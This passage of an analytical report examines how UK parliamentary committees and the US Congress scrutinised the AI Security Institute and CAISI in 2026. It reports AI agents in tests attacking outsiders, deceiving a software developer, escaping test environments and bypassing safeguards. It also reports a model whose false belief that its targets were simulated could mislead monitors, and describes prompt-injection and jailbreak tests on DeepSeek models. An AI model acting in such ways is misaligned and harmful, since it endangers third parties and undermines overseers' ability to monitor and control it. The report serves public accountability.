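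GitHub and the maintainer can compare the account with what they saw, and GitHub has confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. But they cannot tell whether the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions or 25. METR may be able to once it has reviewed the transcripts. The transcripts also need to be checked against other records, because METR found that 7% of those it examined in the OpenAI case were spoofed, as noze reported.

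### What Parliament heard and asked

Narayan's written statement of 7 September covered the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI together. He told MPs that AISI had stopped all relevant activity, investigated, published the results and begun to strengthen its security. He did not give the date or the number of actions, name Mythos 5, or mention the planned METR review. He also listed what agents had done that summer, such as breaking out of a test environment and trying to get people to upload malicious code, but did not say whose agents had done what. MPs would have had to read AISI's own report to learn that an agent in a government test had tried to deceive a software developer.

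The minister, Narayan, said that existing best practice, as advised by the NCSC, together with comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, including AISI's. This implies, perhaps unintentionally, that a government institute that tests AI for security risks had not taken the precautions that another part of government recommends. AISI had described its choices as common practice among testers. Both accounts can be right if common practice was poor. It is unclear how much of the guidance AISI could have followed in July, because the NCSC published its practical advice on deploying AI agents only in August. MPs had no chance to ask Narayan about this on the day.

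Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah had written to him as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), has four questions on the OpenAI case:

- What did it imply for the UK's AI safety framework?
- What reporting requirements apply to such incidents, and are they adequate?
- What had the government discussed with developers about containing their systems, and how confident was it in their testing?
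- Are voluntary commitments still enough?

Onwurah did not ask about AISI's own incident, although it had been public for a month. Her question about reporting applies equally to AISI, because AISI chose to publish and decided when.

Narayan's statement partly answers her first question, as he said the government would consider whether its cyber-security framework, a forthcoming code of practice or NCSC guidance needed strengthening. He said nothing about reporting requirements. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it, but no reply appears to be public. This may be because her committee lost responsibility for AI when committees were reorganised that month. Narayan did answer a letter from Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, within a week. In his reply, Narayan (2026) enclosed a newspaper article he had written on AI regulation and said the government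 was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. He did not mention incident reporting, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up in its November report.

In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. De Zoete was due to appear at the October hearing an hour after policy chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI.

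### What AISI changed

AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring that could flag or block an agent's actions, and a review of how it designs tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests in the meantime. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had made these changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, so AISI may have had to assess that model without its riskiest tests.

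AISI's own researchers have pointed out a weakness in the new monitoring. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, wrongly, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

AISI also promised to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Anthropic ran a comparable audit after four incidents of its own, and reported that Claude had reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan and found no further cases as severe. No title or summary in AISI's list of posts up to late October mentions a result from its audit. If an agent did attack outsiders in an earlier test, the public will probably find out only if AISI publishes the finding.

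AISI itself announced that it was ready to resume testing. Ministers could have kept the tests on hold, but no law required AISI to satisfy an independent body first. Developers have more direct power over testing than Parliament does. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic paused external evaluations after the summer's incidents and did not specify when they would resume.

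## Parliamentary committees and the UK institute in 2026

Three parliamentary committees considered AISI's work in 2026. In February the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the institute's role. The business committee spent the summer trying to meet AISI, and the institute's director appeared before the committee in October. In November the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other select committees, heard the Prime Minister read parts of a letter from AISI.

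### What a committee can compel

House of Commons rules let a select committee send for "persons, papers and records", so it can order people to attend and to hand over documents. This power works best on private individuals and companies in Britain. In November 2018, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee got internal Facebook documents by ordering an American software executive who was visiting London to hand them over. But it could not order Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come from California, and he declined its invitations.

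Only the whole House of Commons can punish someone who refuses to give evidence to a committee, and it last fined anyone in 1666. In April 2019, MPs formally admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to give evidence, and three months later he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser.

| What MPs might want | Can a Commons committee order it? | Usual practice |
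|---|---|---|
| AISI's director as a witness | Yes | The committee invites him, and he speaks for ministers |
| A minister or the Prime Minister as a witness | No | They attend by convention |
| AISI's unpublished test results | In practice, only if the whole House backs it | Ministers decide what to release |
| A developer's documents | Yes, from people and companies in Britain | The committee asks, and the developer decides |
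| A government reply to a report | No | Ministers aim to reply within two months |

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, is a civil servant. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, officials give evidence on behalf of ministers and follow their directions about what to disclose. A committee could make de Zoete attend, but if the minister, Narayan, had told him not to say which developers had refused AISI access, MPs would have to ask Narayan instead. If Narayan refused to say, they could ask the House to vote to demand the information, but a government with a majority can usually win that vote.

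### AISI as a substitute for prior approval

Narayan gave evidence to the human rights committee on 25 February. The uncorrected transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), shows how much he relied on AISI to defend the government's approach. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which British regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks before its release. He gave one example, the legal conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law. He said that in most other areas, regulators check after a product's release whether it complies with the law.

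Chakrabarti compared this with medicines and suggested that Britain had no real system of prior approval for AI. Narayan didn't dispute that, but replied that AISI assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks, while regulators enforce the law afterwards. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

If Britain relies on AISI instead of prior approval, Parliament has more reason to ask how well AISI works. The medicines regulator has to decide whether to license a drug, and it normally publishes a report on the drugs it approves. AISI makes no such decision, so it has none to explain. Its knowledge could still reach a body with legal powers through Ofcom, the communications regulator, which Narayan said AISI often speaks to. He did not say whether AISI passes on its findings about particular models.

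His answer also had an important gap for a human rights committee. Chakrabarti had asked about preventing human rights harms, and discrimination was one of the committee's main concerns, but Peter Kyle had told Parliament a year earlier that AISI would not work on bias. AISI's tests may help protect against cyber-attacks, but they do little to address concerns about, for example, a recruitment tool that rejects people because of their race.

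The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The report contains 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee credited the government with reducing some risks, especially to national security, but called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It wanted high-risk systems to need approval before anyone could provide or use them, and the regulator to be able to take systems off the market. It also proposed banning very powerful systems that risk serious, widespread harm, including by escaping human control.

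Under these proposals, legal duties would replace much of what Narayan had described as cooperation. The proposals would also hold the government to its promise in the King's Speech of July 2024 to seek to legislate on the most powerful models. Rijo notes that the committee quoted the speech.

The committee can require documents and question witnesses, but it can't require the government to act on its report or even to answer it on time. The two-month deadline for a reply passed in mid-November. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it passed "with no commitments", and the campaign group joined others in writing to the Prime Minister and Narayan to complain.

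### The business committee's wait for a meeting

The Business and Trade Committee took up AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and work. At a hearing on 8 July, its chair, Liam Byrne, said the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks, and asked Narayan how Britain could depend less on the United States (transcript in Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Narayan talked mainly about computer chips. He wanted Britain to buy enough of them, use more suppliers and design some itself. In that answer, he did not mention AISI or say whether the delays had affected its tests.

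That month the committee also asked to meet AISI. In his letter of complaint on 7 September, Byrne wrote that the institute had only just responded and that its proposed date fell in the party conference recess. He asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September.

AISI had some excuse for being slow. Between the request and the complaint, Britain got a new Prime Minister, AISI moved to another department, and its agents attacked outsiders during a test. But these events don't really explain why AISI offered MPs a date they couldn't attend. Byrne did not threaten to summon anyone but copied the letter to Narayan, which was probably more useful because de Zoete answers to ministers.

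Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September, apparently to ask about a letter on AI regulation that the minister had supposedly sent to Cabinet colleagues. Narayan replied that he had sent no such letter the week before and had only published a newspaper article. If there had been a letter, the committee would have struggled to get it without his agreement.

On 22 September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced that it had invited four developers and AISI to a hearing. The notice, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), listed possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and what would stop competition from driving down safety standards. Most of the questions were for the companies, and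 none were about what AISI publishes or how it answers to Parliament.

### The hearing of 13 October

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee arranged the hearing as three panels, an hour apart.

| Start | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, all AI researchers |
| 3 pm | Policy heads from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
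| 4 pm | Henry de Zoete of AISI, Cat Little of the Cabinet Office and Alexandra Jones of the business department |

This order was sensible because the committee heard from people with inside knowledge before it questioned the organisations. Kokotajlo and Adler had worked at OpenAI, and Irving had been AISI's chief scientist. MPs put the first panel's evidence to the companies and asked how they worked with AISI. They could then check the companies' answers with de Zoete. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, whom a Commons committee has no power to summon because he is a member of the House of Lords.

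The timing was also good. Narayan's written statement on AISI's access to new models had come out the day before, and MPs had AISI's director and the most senior official in Narayan's department in front of them.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the results the next day in a notice, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne said that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when it would act, but he did not say which of the three officials admitted this. The notice does not report any answers from de Zoete about access to models, publication or AISI's independence from ministers.

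Even so, officials told the committee more than the minister had. Three weeks earlier, Narayan had written only that he was keeping his options open, which could have meant that a decision was close. If Byrne's account is fair, the officials made it clear that there was no decision and no date. That was an admission about government policy, and MPs learned nothing from it about the models AISI had tested.

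The committee also announced an open-ended inquiry. It plans to hold further hearings on particular issues, return to unanswered questions and track what ministers and companies have promised. This could make it harder for AISI or a minister to give a vague answer and wait for the committee to move on. Just before the 2024 election, the science committee asked for the names of developers that had refused access, but its members did not stay together to pursue the request.

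### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. It listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The table shows these gaps alongside the position of AISI and the developers in late 2026.

| Gap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | AISI reports what models can do, without a verdict on whether the risk is acceptable |
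| Legal powers to get access to models | Developers can refuse AISI |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Developers decide which outsiders to let in |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | A company can use a model internally before any outsider has tested it |
| Safety evidence before release | AISI cannot require any |
| Mandatory incident reporting | AISI itself chose when to disclose its July accident |
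| Power to restrict or halt a release | AISI can only advise |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded |
| Liability and redress | Not part of AISI's work |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The former lab employees who testified in October had already left their jobs |

The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to a new model before its release. AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 in September supports this. But the committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law. Parliament could partly get around this by making AISI's access a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the US government had told a developer to wait before giving AISI a model, British customers would then have to wait for it as well, and ministers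 might soon come under pressure to waive the rule.

A right of access would also do little about open-weight models that developers in other countries post online. AISI can test these models once they are released, but by then it is too late to recommend changes.

At present AISI has to find a problem in whatever time the developer allows, and if it finds nothing, the release goes ahead. A duty to provide safety evidence before release would instead require the developer to show why its model is safe enough. Somebody would still have to define "safe enough" and judge the evidence, which may be why the committee put definitions of acceptable risk at the top of its list. If companies decided what counted as good evidence, the duty might do little more than lengthen their system cards.

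The case for mandatory incident reporting is easier to make. The committee pointed to agents that had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. A company that reports such an incident voluntarily risks bad publicity that a less open competitor avoids, and a legal duty would remove the competitor's advantage. However, Parliament would have to include government testers explicitly, because a duty that applied only to developers would not cover AISI, whose own agents caused one of the summer's incidents.

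### A request to Anthropic

Since the report, the committee has pursued the gap in independent verification further than any other. The research group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted parts of the published report on that work. Byrne asked the company for the full version, and it refused on 4 December.

Byrne replied the same day. According to Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers work faster. He accepted that this might justify keeping it from the public, but not from a committee that could read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

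Anthropic's reason is serious. If the missing pages explain how to make AI research faster, a leak could increase the danger that worries Byrne. MPs on his committee do not have security clearance, and a company may doubt that they would keep a commercial secret. Yet Anthropic has said it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and considers them serious. Without the full evidence, MPs can't judge whether those conclusions are too cautious or not cautious enough.

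The committee could try ordering Anthropic's British staff to hand over the report, but they may not have an unredacted copy, and the committee cannot order the American parent company to send one. Byrne therefore requested the report and set a deadline.

Dawn Butler tried the same approach at the 2023 hearing to get the institute's early test results, but did not get them. Byrne's argument to Anthropic would apply equally to an AISI test report. He could put it to Narayan, who has more reason than an American company to care what MPs think of him.

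### What the committee wants for AISI

The ten gaps concern what developers should have to do and what powers the state should have over them. None concerns AISI's own openness. By contrast, in 2024 the science committee wanted a list of the models AISI had tested and those it had been unable to access.

The business committee treats AISI mainly as something to protect. It called the institute's work "invaluable", said this work had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talented people, and urged the government to strengthen both. It warned that the state cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. The warning is reasonable, since a legal right to test models would be of little use without people who knew how to test them. But the committee leaves AISI's record largely unexamined. Six weeks before the committee's report, AISI had announced that it was ready to resume most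 of the tests it had paused after its agents attacked outsiders.

The committee also wrote that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and that research institutions should inform those decisions. On this view, ministers or a regulator would make decisions about models using evidence from AISI.

There are good reasons for AISI not to rule on the models it tests. Developers give it unfinished models partly because it can't fine them or block a release, and they might tell a regulator less. A body that both tested models and ruled on them would also have an interest in defending its own tests. The July accident shows why someone outside AISI should be able to question its methods.

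Keeping AISI separate from a new regulator might not preserve developers' goodwill for long, however. The regulator would have few staff able to assess a frontier model, so it would rely on AISI's results. Developers would realise that a bad score could lead to enforcement, whichever body took the final decision. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in The House magazine, Taylor (2026) described AISI as already treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

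A regulator would probably help outsiders learn what AISI finds, even if AISI published no more than it does now. If the regulator blocked a model, the developer could challenge the decision in court, and the regulator would have to give reasons, which would reveal some of AISI's findings. Today AISI can privately advise a company to delay a release, and the company can ignore the advice without MPs ever learning of the disagreement.

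By convention, the government has until 18 January 2027 to reply to the committee. The Prime Minister gave an early indication of his views when he appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

Prime Ministers attend the Liaison Committee by custom, and it can't order them to come. Byrne, who sits on it as chair of the business committee, asked Andy Burnham how he planned to protect the country from AI-enabled attacks and from systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. Burnham answered by reading from a letter AISI's directors had sent him the day before. Nobody had asked him for the letter, and MPs had no way of knowing about it.

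In the passages he read, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They concluded, again clearly stating their uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, includes a further passage in which AISI's directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

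That last statement creates a difficulty for the committee's proposal on pre-release evidence. If AISI is right, a developer of a much more capable system could not provide good evidence that its safety techniques would work, so a strict duty to provide it would in effect ban the release of such systems until the science improved. Some MPs might want that, but it is a much bigger step than asking for better documentation.

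Burnham followed the letter with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

- People should keep control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.
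- Developers should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Byrne said that the principles echoed much of his committee's report. The two overlap most clearly on incident reporting and independent verification. But Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, and in this exchange he did not promise a British law. When Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, Burnham said he had been talking to them directly and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

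The government published AISI's four-page letter that afternoon and a two-page letter from the Prime Minister to the committee that evening (Burnham (2026), in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). Burnham had also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A Prime Minister can release that figure at his discretion, but a member of the public would have had little chance of getting it through a freedom of information request, because the centre is part of GCHQ.

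The quoted passages from AISI's letter contain no test scores and name no model or developer, so publishing them gave attackers nothing useful and revealed no company's secrets. The usual arguments for keeping AISI's test data confidential therefore do not apply to publishing its conclusions from that data. AISI still gave no verdict on a particular product, but it did judge where the whole field was heading. This is a notable change for an institute that has repeatedly declined to say whether any model is safe.

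The quoted passages give AISI's judgement without the data behind it, so a reader can't tell how much AISI relied on its own tests and how much on what companies had told it. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and he told MPs that his announcement drew on conversations with the labs as well as on AISI's advice. AISI may well have reached its view independently, but MPs would need to ask how it did so.

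Reporting can also lose the uncertainty in such a judgement. Reuters reported that AISI had written that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that Byrne posted, those are Burnham's own words, spoken after he finished quoting AISI. AISI had called the matter highly uncertain.

One published letter is also not enough to show whether AISI's view had changed, because its earlier private advice is not public. In February Narayan had welcomed a shift in the international debate away from "super long-term risk" and towards harms that people experience now. Nine months later the Prime Minister was warning about loss of control. AISI may have become more worried in between, or it may have given ministers the same warning in February. A letter every six months would make changes in AISI's view much easier to see, particularly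 if ministers had to publish even the letters they found inconvenient.

MPs can already check one promise. On 30 November, the MP David Reed asked whether Britain had discussed Anthropic's pause on its next model with the United States. Three days later, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied that AISI would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami (Reed and Elmore). The business committee can also call de Zoete back to explain the evidence behind his letter. He would have to come if the committee ordered him to, but ministers could still tell him not to disclose the test results.

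## Congress and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Congress has stronger powers over a testing body than the House of Commons has over AISI. Its committees can subpoena officials and documents, and Congress can attach conditions to an agency's budget or require it by law to report. The majority party controls these powers, so members of the minority mostly rely on letters and questions at hearings. Most of the known scrutiny of CAISI has come in letters from members of both parties.

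### The letter of December 2023

On 2 November 2023, in the week the United States announced its institute, NIST officials told House Science Committee staff that they planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. There was no apparent competition or public notice. This account comes from a spokeswoman for Frank Lucas, the Republican who then chaired the committee, in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. She said lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on the institute on 17 November or in a briefing to congressional staff on 11 December.

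Three days after that briefing, Lucas wrote to NIST with Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, and colleagues from both parties. They asked how the institute would fund research and who would oversee it, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). They were also worried about the quality of the research. In a footnote, they gave an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review, a report on AI and biological weapons by RAND, the think tank reportedly in line for an award.

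NIST said publicly that month that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. This addressed the complaint about competition but gave few of the details the members wanted. It is unclear whether the letter changed NIST's plan or whether the plan had never been as firm as the staff thought. The committee could notice the omission in December only because NIST had briefed its staff privately in November.

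Ten weeks later, Lofgren and other signers asked the House Appropriations Committee for an extra $10 million to set up the institute, according to the Office of Representative Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Their support probably gave NIST more reason to listen to their criticism.

Later in 2024, committees in both houses approved bills to give the institute a legal basis, but neither became law. The commerce secretary could therefore change its name and purpose the following year without a vote in Congress.

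### A new name and mission

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the center would stay within the agency and become industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. Like the British institute, which had changed its name four months earlier, CAISI now concentrates on threats such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

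CAISI also has tasks that the British institute does not. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing rival countries' AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks make CAISI partly a promoter of American industry, which is relevant when interpreting its comparisons of American and Chinese models.

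That page's title uses the center's newest name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI, though most of the letters and reports about its work in 2026 use the older name.

### Chinese models and American models

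In September 2025, CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models, comparing three from DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. In one set of tests, researchers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

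These differences are large, but tests on a downloaded model measure only the refusals that its developer trained into it, and a company that offers a model as a service can add filters on top. The results are therefore more useful to a business that wants to run DeepSeek's model itself than to someone using DeepSeek's app. CAISI also tested how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which is reasonable to measure but will tend to make Chinese models look worse than American ones.

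Lutnick presented the results as a national victory. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*, he called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and credited the President's AI plan. Such enthusiasm from a minister gives sceptics grounds to ask whether CAISI could have published the opposite result, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

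The next DeepSeek evaluation provides some reassurance. Only months after Lutnick had boasted that American models had the cost advantage, CAISI reported that a Chinese model had one. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the best American models across a set of benchmarks, but found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

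AISI found a smaller lag of four to seven months for the same model, but it measured only cyber skills.

| Models | Published | How the testers got them | Main public finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (American) | Late 2024, with AISI | Voluntary access before release | Scores by subject, with no verdict on safety |
| Three DeepSeek models (Chinese) | September 2025 | Publicly available | Behind American models on performance, cost and security |
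| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) | Spring 2026 | Publicly available | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Summer 2026 | Publicly available | Assessment of an open-weight model released on 16 June |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | July 2026, with AISI | Publicly available | Safeguards did not stop it attempting offensive cyber operations |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | After mid-August 2026 | Publicly available | Assessment of a model released on 14 August |

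Judging by its summaries, NIST's list of CAISI publications contains no report on a named American model since the one on o1. The closest is a 2025 post about working with leading American developers. OpenAI gave more detail about this work, disclosing that CAISI had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. British ministers have not given MPs this kind of concrete example, though this one came from the company.

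The obvious explanation for the gap is that CAISI relies on American developers' consent for access to their models, and a developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next one. CAISI can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, and it has no relationship with DeepSeek to protect. The White House also explicitly instructed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate".

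But consent can't be the whole explanation. Once an American company releases a model to the public, CAISI can test that version too, and it has done so to get American scores for comparison in its DeepSeek reports. CAISI could use the same kind of access to publish a separate report on GPT-5's weaknesses, but apparently it prefers not to or has been told not to. In April 2026 Americans could read a British government report on what Claude Mythos Preview could do in a cyber-attack, but CAISI's list contained no equivalent.

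### The pause in publication

CAISI has agreements to test models from at least five American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. That month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They would also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI, whose job is to lead unclassified evaluations, is not one of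 the three agencies.

A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as a pause while the government carried out the order. It also describes it as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

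Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within three weeks. In a letter, he supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. This argument is useful because members of the President's own party can make it without distrusting American companies or the administration.

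The pause was only partial. CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the newspaper's story. The joint report on Kimi K3 and the assessment of GLM-5.3 followed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, was too broad when it said in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Neither of the newest items in NIST's news list in early December was a report on a particular model. One was guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and the other was a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

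There is a decent case for treating Chinese open-weight models differently. If CAISI finds a flaw in a closed American model, it can tell the developer, who can fix it for every user at once. Nobody can fix every downloaded copy of a Chinese open-weight model at once, so a public warning may be the only remedy. The risk of helping attackers is, by itself, a weaker reason for the difference, because an attacker can run an open-weight model with no company watching. If publishing cyber scores helps attackers choose a model, CAISI's reports on Chinese models should be among the first it stops publishing.

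Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He cited press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, even though CAISI was supposed to study both under the administration's AI plan (Khanna, 2026). He asked why the government had blocked CAISI's reports, why it had removed the material on testing agreements, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He requested answers by 1 September.

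As a member of the minority, Khanna could not compel the commerce secretary, Lutnick, to reply. Lofgren was also waiting for answers, and on 19 October she publicly demanded that Lutnick and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, respond to outstanding requests, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

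### CAISI and the restrictions on Anthropic

Ten days after signing the executive order, the administration used much blunter powers against Anthropic. The most detailed public chronology is in a 3 August letter from five Democratic senators to six senior officials, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States |
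| Within hours | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, because it could not reliably check users' nationality |
| 26 June | Commerce let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the restrictions |

The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which the senators said was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. They did not know who had made the finding, or whether it showed that the models were more dangerous than others on the market. A jailbreak alone would probably not set Anthropic apart, since Britain's AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

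CAISI was an obvious candidate to have done the technical work, because it belongs to the department that issued the order and it looks for jailbreaks. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and the NSA could have found the problem or an outside researcher could have reported it. Seven weeks after the government shut down two commercial products worldwide, the five senators still had to ask which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risk and decide on restrictions. They named CAISI among seven bodies whose role they wanted explained.

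A published finding would have been especially useful here because someone who distrusted the June order could suspect a political motive. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he used to work. The government published nothing that would settle the question. Even a summary of what the jailbreak made possible, and whether rival models had the same weakness, would have helped.

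The senators asked for the criteria behind such restrictions, the legal authority for them, and a way for companies to challenge them. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Allowing an annex stops officials from using one secret detail as a reason to withhold the whole answer. The senators also argued that only a law could make the process predictable, and that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

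On the same day, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not release the document or say which measures the framework would use or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret five weeks later. A list of test questions might need to be kept secret, but it is hard to see why the general rules of a voluntary scheme would.

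### Who runs the center

Members of Congress also had trouble knowing whom to question. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Fall, who led CAISI after Burns, resigned in July after about three months. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced Fall out. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining NIST's director, and in November the center still had no permanent leader.

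By then, control had partly moved to the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage CAISI with him, according to a Commerce official quoted in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Budd had sent his letter to those two, while Khanna sent his to Lutnick. With three people in charge, each could plausibly leave it to another to reply to the letters.

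The move might not be bad for the center. The Associated Press reported that some people expect it to bring more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear political interference with findings. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, so more money would help. AISI also moved close to its head of government in 2026 and kept publishing reports on named American models, so being near the White House is not enough to explain CAISI's silence. But CAISI's pause came about two months after Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly joined its management, so the critics have some reason to worry.

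### What a freedom of information request could get

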